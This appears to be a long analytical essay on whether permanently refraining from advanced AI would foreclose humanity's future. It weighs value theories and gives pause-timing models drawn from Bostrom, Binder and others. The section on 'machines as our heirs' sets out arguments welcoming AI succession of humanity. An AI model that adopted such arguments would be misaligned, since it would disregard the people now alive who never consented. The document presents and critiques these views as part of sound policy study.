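One ban can affect several routes to a great future, so counting the routes separately makes the future look safer than it is. Suppose a ban leaves emulation, enhancement and slow research open, and each independently has a 30% chance of leading to a great future. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 66%. If there is instead a 50% chance that the ban blocks all three, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 33%.

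If any of these routes eventually led to advanced AI, withholding AI now would only delay it. Under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, this is likely as long as science in general continues. Never building AI would lose nearly everything only if crewed ships, narrow automation, emulation, enhancement and slow research all failed, or if something blocked them all. Nothing known in physics makes AI necessary for reaching other stars. A ban on most new technology or a permanent collapse therefore seems more likely to cause such a complete failure than the lack of AI alone.

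The table measures losses by the number of future lives, assuming that humanity survives the wait.

| Technological assumption | What humanity could do without advanced AI | Loss from never building it |
|---|---|---|
| Only advanced AI can settle other stars | Live on Earth, and perhaps elsewhere around the Sun | Total, for practical purposes |
| Crewed ships can reach nearby stars but not other galaxies | Settle the Milky Way | Partial: 250 million times Earth's potential remains, but very little of the reachable universe's |
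| Narrow automation can settle other galaxies and bring up people there | Live as biological humans in many galaxies | Partial if emulated lives also count, since 10^34 years of life is far below 10^54; otherwise possibly negligible |
| Emulation works and the ban allows it | Settle galaxies with emulated people | Negligible, unless superintelligence would make far better use of the same resources |
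| Enhanced people or slow research lead to advanced AI later | Build advanced AI after a delay | Negligible, because "never" turns out to be "later" |
| A mature civilisation could build superintelligence but refuses | Use every other technology | Negligible if those technologies achieve nearly as much; otherwise partial, and permanent only if the refusal is locked in |
| The ban on AI also stops emulation, enhancement and most other new technology | Stay close to present capabilities | Total, for practical purposes, if it lasts |

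## On which values would never building it be a loss?

If we judge futures by the number of lives they contain, a happy billion years on Earth is an almost total loss compared with a settled universe. Many people would find that conclusion strange. Whether they should accept it depends on what they think makes a future good.

### If every happy life adds value

Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* retells a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit used to argue for something close to this. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. The first war kills nearly as many people as the second, but Parfit thought the second was far worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild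 and have descendants for a very long time.

By the same reasoning, never building advanced AI would be nearly as bad as extinction if only advanced AI can settle space. Bostrom thinks biological humans could live a total of 10^34 years, and staying on Earth would lose all but one part in 10^16 of that total.

Someone who is not a utilitarian but cares about friendship, knowledge or beauty will get the same ratio if they think twice as much of it is twice as good.

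### If only people who exist anyway count

On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the people who would have lived around other stars lose nothing. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, but doesn't count the prevention of future lives as a wrong. A ban on AI that everyone survives need not cause such suffering or trauma.

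Never building advanced AI could still be a terrible loss for the eight billion people alive today. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett says that AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for disease and ageing. One of his readers guessed that ageing might end in 50 to 100 years with superintelligence, but take more than 1,000 years to end without it.

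A person-affecting view can give strong reasons against a long ban, but almost none for worrying in particular that the ban might be permanent. A woman who dies in 2060 for lack of a cure loses the same amount whether the ban ends in 2160 or never.

Extending the view to future people who will exist whatever we choose changes little, because there are so few of them. A worldwide ban would affect who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have been born without it. Almost nobody in 2300 could say the ban had made their own life worse, even if everyone was poor. Some philosophers reject or revise the view for this reason.

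Many people who deny that happy lives add value still think that miserable lives subtract it. If both views are right, creating a vast population can make the world worse but never better.

### If suffering matters more than happiness

Suffering-focused views give strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Their supporters argue that nobody is harmed by the absence of a pleasure that no one misses, while a person in agony is harmed however much pleasure others enjoy. They doubt that any number of pleasant afternoons could make up for one life of torture.

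On these views, settling space could be a disaster. The writer Brian Tomasik has argued that settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, or run huge numbers of simulated minds that suffer. If one in a million of Bostrom's 10^34 years of life were spent in agony, that would be 10^28 years of agony, ten billion times the total years of life humans could have on Earth. Someone who gives a miserable life 1,000 times the weight of a happy one would call the future good only if fewer than about one life in a thousand were miserable.

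Foreclosure might therefore be welcome, but that depends on what would happen instead. A billion years on Earth would also contain suffering, including that of wild animals, which advanced AI might help relieve. If crueller aliens would otherwise take the galaxies, even someone who cares only about suffering might want humanity's descendants to get there first.

### If machines are our heirs

A few researchers would welcome machines that replace us. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's offspring in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, made a similar case in a 2023 talk on AI succession. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis imagined a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. Cosmists would see keeping intelligence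 at the human level forever as a cosmic tragedy.

Cosmists compare advanced AI to a child, and parents don't usually regret being surpassed by their children. Evolution produced humans without aiming at them, and if knowledge and creativity are valuable, it seems parochial to insist that they stay in human bodies. Cosmists therefore see never building AI as the central danger, and they don't regard the end of humanity as a decisive objection to building it.

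Sutton thinks the succession is practically inevitable. He argues that no one authority can speak for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. If he is right, there is little reason to fear that advanced AI will never be built. Cosmists have more reason to fear this, since they think the Terrans might win.

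Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts part of this. She writes that, from an impartial standpoint, replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI is both intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences). Even an AI that isn't sentient might be an acceptable successor if it created many other beings with good lives. In a forum commentary on her paper, Grilo (2024) says that getting AI to maximise happiness matters more than avoiding human extinction, though he thinks avoiding extinction may be a good proxy for that goal this century.

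Whether machines can feel makes a large practical difference. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* warns of worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with something, such as machines incapable of feeling, without realising that it is much less valuable. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine can feel. Anyone who values experience therefore has a reason to wait for such a test before handing the future to machines, but someone who values intelligence for its own sake does not. Neither position gives the people now alive, most of whom have never been asked, a reason to accept being replaced.

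### Is a modest future a catastrophe?

Bostrom puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. In the original version of *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that this builds a contested ideal into the study of existential risk.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach "techno-utopian". It combines total utilitarianism, the transhumanist view that moving beyond present human nature is valuable, and the belief that the far future should often dominate our choices. They doubt that many people share this combination. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. In another, 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association responded in 2007, and 90% of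 them were men.

These surveys are weak evidence about what most people would think of a world without AI, because the public was not asked that question in either one. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that relying on one unrepresentative view is risky when nobody knows which view is right.

Cremer and Kemp think Ord's more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, has the same problem. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is. But people can't tell which dangers threaten their potential until they have some idea of what it is. A permanent ban on AI would destroy that potential for someone who thinks it lies in the galaxies, but might protect it for someone who thinks it lies in a free and equal life on Earth. Cremer and Kemp would therefore study the causes of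 extinction separately from the question of which societies are good.

Bostrom can partly reply that his definitions are descriptive and don't imply that extinction and stagnation are equally bad. But he also recommends that people acting for the good of the world prioritize avoiding existential catastrophe, so how he classifies outcomes affects what he would have them do.

In the comments on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's forum post about the paper, one reader was troubled by the suggestion that a long future without industry might be acceptable, because nearly half of all children might die in such a world. Another replied that such a future is tolerable under some moral codes and not others, which was the paper's point. Child mortality is a powerful argument against giving up industry, but a ban on advanced AI alone would leave vaccines and clean water in place.

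A critic in the same discussion complained that the paper often asserted its case without arguing for it and ignored replies its opponents had already made. He also pointed out that it doesn't discuss how future generations could take part in democratic decisions. This is a serious difficulty for any permanent choice about AI, because people living in 10,000 years can't vote on either a ban meant to last forever or the launch of superintelligence. A ban they could lift would give them more say than either of those choices.

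Some of the disagreement may come from the word "humanity". According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord doesn't mean the word to exclude the value of the environment or other animals. Someone could accept his definition and still think that looking after the Earth is a large part of our potential.

### The case for staying on Earth

Some people value the survival of humanity in itself but don't think more people would be better. A billion good years on Earth would give them nearly everything they want. Others might say that a life gets its worth from things like love, justice and a home, and that settling another galaxy adds nothing to these.

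*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a "Common-sense utopia" that many people would find hard to improve on. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, and they can choose to live on Earth or beyond it. They are free and wonderfully happy, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill and Assadi's intuition is that nobody should give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good that better future might be.

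If that intuition is right, common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best possible future. Total utilitarians have to value it much less. If it lasted a billion years, people would live 10^20 years in total, which is 10^−14 of Bostrom's 10^34. Total utilitarians should therefore give up the utopia for any chance better than one in 100 trillion of settling the universe. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt that value simply adds up.

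Banning AI wouldn't by itself produce such a utopia. MacAskill and Assadi describe one in which science and technology continue to advance, so a regime that froze all technology wouldn't qualify. Under a narrower ban, people would still have to end war and poverty without AI.

One way to make room for a modest future is to put a ceiling on value:

V = f(W)

Here W is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, and f rises with W but levels off. If a good future on Earth already brings f close to its upper limit, never building AI loses very little.

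MacAskill and Assadi find this implausible for several reasons, including that the value of what we do today would depend on how well ancient Egyptians and distant aliens lived. And if many aliens exist, humanity's effect on the total may be so small that the curve is almost straight over that range, so more lives would again add value nearly in proportion to their number.

A utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, but a hell ten times as large does seem about ten times as bad. If so, there is a limit to how good the future can be, but not to how bad it can be. Suppose a utopia the size of one solar system comes close to that limit. There are about 10^22 reachable star systems, so a universe full of misery could be roughly 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that worst case were more than one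 in 10^22.

MacAskill and Assadi use this as an argument against relying on a ceiling, while someone with a suffering-focused view might accept the conclusion. The conclusion is awkward for anyone who thinks Earth is enough. On their view, settling space would bring almost no benefit and could do enormous harm, so they should be glad if it were permanently ruled out. They could avoid this conclusion by refusing to let such tiny probabilities guide them, but total utilitarians could use the same rule to refuse the gamble with Common-sense utopia.

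### Which assumptions does the claim need?

Barnett finds four assumptions in Bostrom's argument that safety is worth a very long delay, and he thinks none of them is overwhelmingly convincing. The claim that never building advanced AI would foreclose the long-run future of intelligence needs to assume less, because it compares never building it with eventually building it.

| Barnett's assumption | What the foreclosure claim needs |
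|---|---|
| Twice the resources produce twice the value | A settled universe is worth much more than Earth alone |
| People now alive can be replaced at no moral cost | Possible future lives count, whether or not existing people count for more |
| Delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation is | A civilisation with AI would use it for something valuable |
| Value matters equally whenever it occurs | Nearly the same: value in the far future keeps most of its weight |

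Never leaving Earth could lose almost all potential value even if extra years of life have steeply diminishing value. If value rose with the square root of the total years people live, Earth's 10^18 years would be worth 10^9 and the universe's 10^34 would be worth 10^17, so staying on Earth would lose all but one part in 100 million. If value rose with the logarithm instead, the figures would be 18 and 34, and the loss would be 47%.

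Giving existing people extra weight strengthens the case against a permanent ban if AI would cure their diseases, and weakens it if AI would kill them. Barnett thinks such views make delay itself harmful, and he cites a paper by Jones suggesting that a surprisingly high existential risk may be acceptable in exchange for getting AI sooner.

Barnett doubts the third assumption most. People who worry about giving AI the right values think human values are fragile. If they are, he argues, thousands of years of cultural and biological change could also make civilisation lose them. Suppose each century of a ban carries a 1% chance that people permanently lose the values needed to use the galaxies well. About 10% of the future's expected value would be gone after 1,000 years, and about 63% after 10,000 years.

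A ban could therefore cause something close to foreclosure even if it ended while nearly all the galaxies were still reachable. But values can also improve, as they did when most societies abolished slavery after tolerating it for thousands of years. A civilisation that waited might make better use of AI than ours would. Barnett's doubt makes the effect of a long delay harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the effect would be bad.

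Discounting would change the claim more. If AI would bring the same benefit every year, and people discount the future at 1% a year, a 300-year ban would lose 95% as much value as a permanent one. On those values, a long pause is nearly as bad as never building AI, but only because benefits in the far future count for almost nothing.

### A catastrophe or a missed opportunity?

Greaves compares several definitions of existential catastrophe and prefers one based on expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She says that "large" might mean 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

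Greaves rejects the idea that humanity's potential is the best future still possible. If a worldwide dictatorship had a 1% chance of ever being overthrown, the best future would still be possible, yet most people would call the takeover a catastrophe. Almost any ban on AI could in principle end, so on that definition almost no ban would count as a catastrophe. Under her preferred definition, a ban with a 99% chance of lasting forever could count, but one with a 17% chance, as in an earlier example, probably would not, because most of the expected value would remain.

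In another of her examples, a dictatorship is secretly locked in. The catastrophe happens when the dictators take over, even though everyone else finds out only later. A ban on AI could also do its worst damage unnoticed. The decisive moment might come decades after governments signed the treaty, when some regime became able to stop anyone from ever lifting the ban.

Greaves also discusses "existential eucatastrophes", events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. She says future ones might include friendly advanced AI and the settlement of space. If a great future with AI was very unlikely anyway, never building AI would be a missed eucatastrophe but might not be a catastrophe.

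Suppose a great future with AI is worth 100, a future on Earth is worth 1, and these are the only possibilities. If the great future has a 50% chance, a permanent ban destroys 98% of expected value. At a 1% chance, the ban destroys about 50%, which is on the borderline of counting as a catastrophe, and at a 0.1% chance it destroys only 9%. For a total utilitarian, the great future is worth about 10^16 times as much as Earth. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching it would account for nearly all of the expected value, so permanently losing that chance would count as a catastrophe.

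### Futures between great and worthless

It is tempting to assume that the future will be either close to the best possible or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". If it were true, people who care about the long run could concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think they should also care about how good the future is if humanity avoids one. They split the effect of an action into two parts:

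(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, x is the action, and b is what happens without that action.

In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later year 5% worse. If K_b is 1, the lower risk is a gain of 0.01 and the worse years are a loss of 0.05, so the government does more harm than good even though it reduces existential risk. A ban on AI could also do more harm than good if it made people safer but left them with a permanently poorer culture.

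One argument for Dichotomy is that any sufficiently good civilisation will eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their wealth and turn to moral projects, but some could fill galaxies with temples to their god or collect stars as a hobby.

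Another argument is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than most likely uses, so that every other future is almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But most people whom MacAskill and Assadi asked would not accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though they might just have been afraid to die. Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups could divide up space and only some might choose those uses, so the value of the future as a whole could be anywhere between almost worthless and the best possible.

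In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill says that even if we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of the value we could have had. Forethought's *Better Futures* concludes that there may be more to gain from improving the future we get if we survive than from making survival more likely.

This hardly changes the conclusion for total utilitarians. A civilisation with AI that achieved only 1% of what was possible would still be worth 10^32 good years, 10^14 times as much as Earth alone. It matters far more to someone who thinks Common-sense utopia is worth a thousandth of the best future. If a civilisation with AI also achieved only a thousandth of the best future's value, because it used its galaxies badly, then on this view nothing would be lost by staying on Earth, provided the people there built the utopia.

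MacAskill and Assadi also think that advanced AI is one of the two most plausible causes of lock-in, along with the division of space among different groups. Unlike people, an AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored versions. A world without advanced AI would lack this way of making a ban permanent, although a regime might still make one permanent with simpler surveillance. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties include clauses requiring governments to reauthorise them. A ban with such a clause would need fresh support from each later generation.

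## How does the risk of never compare with the risk of building too soon?

Human extinction caused by superintelligence can't be undone, and a pause on AI that never ends is also a mistake nobody corrects. On the impersonal view, both mistakes destroy the same long-run future, so a single calculation can include them.

### A break-even chance

Suppose that building advanced AI now carries a 10% risk of permanently losing the long-run future, and that a 20-year pause would let safety researchers halve that risk to 5%. Both figures are invented. The pause would also add a background risk of 1.5%, roughly what Ord's judgments imply for 20 years, and there is some probability p that the pause never ends.

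Building now succeeds with a probability of 90%. Waiting succeeds only if humanity survives the pause, the pause ends and the launch goes well, which has a probability of

0.95 × 0.985 × (1 − p)

This is higher than 0.90 only if p is below about 3.8%. The calculation ignores the value lost during the 20 years, which is far too small to affect the answer.

It's unclear whether a real pause would pass this test. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that humanity holds off indefinitely at 1% to 10%, which includes values above and below 3.8%. But that range covers every way of holding off, and some kinds of pause are much more likely to end than others.

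If x_0 is the risk of building now, x_1 the risk after the pause and b the background risk during it, the break-even value of p is

1 − (1 − x_0) / ((1 − x_1) × (1 − b))

When all the risks are small, this is close to x_0 − x_1 − b, the risk that research removes minus the risk that waiting adds. The table shows results for different inputs.

| Risk if built now | Risk after 20 years | Background risk | Waiting is better if the chance of a permanent pause is below |
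|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.5% | Never better |
| 10% | 1% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.5% | Never better |
| 50% | 25% | 1.5% | 32% |
| 90% | 45% | 1.5% | 82% |

The risk of building now matters most, because it limits how much risk a pause can remove. Someone who puts that risk at 2% and expects research to halve it should build now, even if the pause is certain to end. Someone who puts it at 90% should prefer the pause, even with an 80% chance that it never ends. Raising the background risk from 0.2% to 4% moves the break-even chance by only about four percentage points.

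The calculation also treats a world without AI as worthless, which earlier sections gave reasons to doubt. If that world had half the value of a good future with AI, perhaps because people could still settle the Milky Way, the break-even chance in the original example would rise from 3.8% to 8.1%. If it had more than about 91% of the value, the pause would be better even if it were certain to last forever.

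People who would welcome machine successors can make the opposite correction. If an AI that replaced us would achieve half the value of a good future, the break-even chance falls to 1.1%. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a related argument that the usual case for delay isn't strictly utilitarian. A utilitarian could still favour delay, for example if they think the machines wouldn't be conscious in a way that matters or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering.

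### How long to wait

A 20-year pause may not be the best length. In 2021, Damon Binder worked out a simple model of the best time to launch superintelligence, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote. Safety research makes the launch less dangerous as time passes. If h is again the yearly background risk and a(t) is the chance that a launch in year t would go well, the overall chance of success is

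e^(−h × t) × a(t)

Another year of waiting multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by slightly less than one, and the chance of a good launch by slightly more than one. The best time to launch is when these effects cancel out:

a′(t) / a(t) = h

People should wait while the proportional rate at which safety is improving is above the background risk, and launch advanced AI once it falls to the same level.

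If research reduces the launch risk at a steady proportional rate k, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

h / (h + k)

In the 20-year example, k is about 3.5% a year and h about 0.076%, so people should launch when the risk reaches 2.1%, which takes 45 years. The extra 25 years help only a little, raising the break-even chance of a permanent pause from 3.8% to 4.9%.

In this model, waiting forever is never the best choice, however dangerous the launch, because a constant background risk eventually destroys any civilisation. That conclusion would fail if people could make the world safe without advanced AI.

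The model can include the danger of a permanent pause in two ways. If each year of waiting brings a further chance that the pause becomes permanent, this chance adds to h. At 0.2% a year, the best wait in the example falls from 45 years to about nine, and above roughly 0.3% a year it falls to zero. But the danger might instead come from starting a pause at all, for instance because the campaign for it makes superintelligence shameful. Keeping the pause short would then not reduce the danger, so a pause would be worth starting only if it lasted long enough to make the launch much safer.

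### The value of keeping the option open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices that nobody can reverse, such as whether to build in a wild valley. People who leave the valley alone this year can still build there next year, but once they build, they can't get the wilderness back. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when building looks slightly better on present evidence.

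The same reasoning seems to favour waiting to build superintelligence, since a disastrous launch is irreversible and researchers are still learning how to prevent one. If they find and fix every flaw in the 20-year example, the launch risk falls to zero and the break-even chance of a permanent pause rises from 3.8% to 8.6%. Finding flaws they can't fix helps only if people have a better option than launching, such as living well without superintelligence.

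But the option-value argument for waiting holds only if people can still choose to build later. They could leave the valley alone for a century and still build there, whereas a pause on AI could end in lock-in. In the example, even gaining perfect knowledge of how to build AI safely wouldn't justify a pause with a 10% chance of never ending.

Competition can also take away humanity's option, because one company's restraint doesn't preserve it if another company goes ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies option theory to a race for AGI. In its model, the chance of a safe AGI rises with the time a developer spends on safety research, and launching without any almost guarantees disaster. But a developer who takes that time may lose the race, and developers justify hurrying by believing they are better at safety than their rivals.

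### Bostrom's models for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which takes only the person-affecting view, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades, unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would live for another 1,400 years on average, because medicine would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

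(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The results are less extreme once people can wait for safer AI. Let m_0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m_1 the rate after it, 1 in 1,400. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m_0 − m_1) / (m_0 + k)

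This closely resembles Binder's rule, but with ordinary deaths in place of human extinction. In the model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, about 30 times the background risk of 0.08% that Ord's judgments imply. The table shows how much this difference matters when safety research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year. The middle column comes from Bostrom, and the last applies Binder's rule, assuming the pause is certain to end.

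| Risk if launched now | Best wait for the life expectancy of people now alive | Best wait for humanity's chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 3 years |
| 5% | None | 18 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 31 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 40 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 44 years |

People who agree about every fact could therefore disagree by decades about when to build advanced AI. Bostrom's short waits are not evidence about what is best for the long-run future.

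Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, and most of the waits stay fairly short. With a 50% starting risk, discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value extra years of life less the more they have, it rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21%. Very long waits are best only when the danger is great and research is slow. With a 99% starting risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years without discounting and 825 years with it.

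One figure in the basic results seems to be wrong. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom gives a wait of 14.3 years. A reader who recreated the model got 31.4 years, and the formula above also gives 31.4.

### Pausing just before launch

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, they reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, the best pause before launching it is 1.3 years.

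In a related scenario, AGI is still ten years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year in the meantime. The best pause is only 3.6 months. But if people could also choose when to build AGI, those now alive would do better to follow Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by building it at once and then pausing for 1.3 years.

Bostrom also considers what testing would add when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run another test each time they cut the risk by another 20%. Testing lengthened the average wait in one scenario from 3.9 years to just over five and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raised the risk. Testing left people better off in all eight scenarios,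 by 0.06% to 3.6%. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

The tests have option value because they let people launch a system that looks safe and hold back one that doesn't. They are useful only if the people in charge would delay a launch after a bad result.

A short, late pause could also be attractive on the impersonal view. At the rate of risk reduction Bostrom assumes for the first 0.3 years, a pause of less than four months would cut a 10% risk to about 7%. It would be worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent were below 3.2%. That limit is almost as high as the 3.8% limit for the 20-year pause, and a four-month pause should be much less likely to become permanent.

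Getting the timing of a pause right would be hard. Jack Clark of Anthropic, summarizing the paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*), writes that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, since pausing too early hurts and pausing too late achieves nothing.

The plan also assumes that the danger begins at launch, whereas in Gan's model it is already present between the automation of software engineering and the arrival of systems that outperform top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. A 12-month pause at the start of the period, with computing power moved from AI research to safety research, cuts the risk to 15%, and starting the pause later does not lower it further.

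Pausing later is clearly better in Gan's scenario only if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless. The best time to start the pause is then around month nine, when the risk is slightly lower than with an immediate pause (27% instead of 30%). These figures depend on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

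### Objections to Bostrom's models

Many readers objected to the person-affecting view itself. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit pointed out that living people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as whether their children have happy lives and whether the world ends. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. He also argued that governments put less weight on people who might exist in the distant future than on their present citizens.

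Another commenter thought the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a very slim chance of immortality. The comparison isn't exact, since they had no technology with a realistic prospect of ending ageing. But most of us would be glad they didn't take that gamble on our behalf, which is a good reason to give future people some weight.

Giving future generations even a little weight makes a large difference. One reader assumed that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk from building AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait before building then rises from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Under the same assumption, every wait in Bostrom's basic results becomes at least four years.

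The mathematician Olle Häggström also says in *Full speed ahead!* that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, a rise in average life expectancy is poor evidence that people would want to take that risk.

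The go/no-go model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. One critic observed that almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. On the impersonal view, a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

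Other readers questioned the outcomes in the model. Powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, or only a few people might get the longer lives. If 3% of people gained 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy would be about 81 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 50%.

Perhaps the most important practical objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. A commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is. In his basic model, if the risk from building superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If medicine cut the present death rate by 90%, the best wait would be almost 24 years.

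Bostrom considers what would happen if the death rate fell as far without superintelligence as he expects it to fall with it. If AGI is already available and the risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. The increase is smaller than in the basic model partly because he assumes that safety research soon slows and that people discount the future. He told his critics that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, but that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

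### What would each side have to believe?

Supporters of putting safety first usually think that a launch now would very probably be a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain. If the risk were 95% and 20 years of work would cut it to 50%, a pause would be worthwhile on the impersonal view even if it had an 89% chance of never ending. MIRI can therefore consistently call a permanent ban a tragedy and still propose a treaty with no end date.

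Some economic models also support large sacrifices for safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner acting for society's benefit would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly if the planner is patient and AI brings fast growth. But the sacrifice in that calculation is lost consumption, so the result doesn't show that people should risk losing superintelligence forever to remove an equally small danger.

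Supporters of acceleration tend to think that the risk from AI is low, that waiting would barely reduce it, or that the people now dying matter more than possible future people. On the impersonal view, someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% has no reason to accept a 20-year pause with a 1.5% background risk, even if research during the pause would make AI perfectly safe. One of the strongest defenders of acceleration in the LessWrong discussion admitted that his case depended largely on the risk from AI being low.

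People who favour a conditional pause think the risk of building too soon is substantial, but expect a fairly short period of research or testing to reduce it a lot. They would stop when a system looks dangerous and continue once the evidence improves. Their position depends on keeping the pause temporary, so they need agreed conditions for ending it as well as for starting it.

| Position | Risk of launching now | What waiting would achieve | Chance that a pause never ends | Whose future counts |
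|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | High | A lot, though it may take decades | Worth accepting | Often possible future people too |
| Acceleration | Low, or worth taking to prevent deaths from ageing | Little | A serious concern | Often mainly people now alive |
| Conditional pause | Substantial but uncertain | A lot, fairly quickly | Low if the pause is short or has clear exit conditions | Either |

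Some of these disagreements are about facts that people could investigate, especially how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Others are about values, and evidence alone wouldn't settle them. Even if everyone agreed that the risk is 20%, that it falls by 10% a year and that a pause would certainly end, someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive would want to launch in eight months, while someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival would want to wait 31 years.
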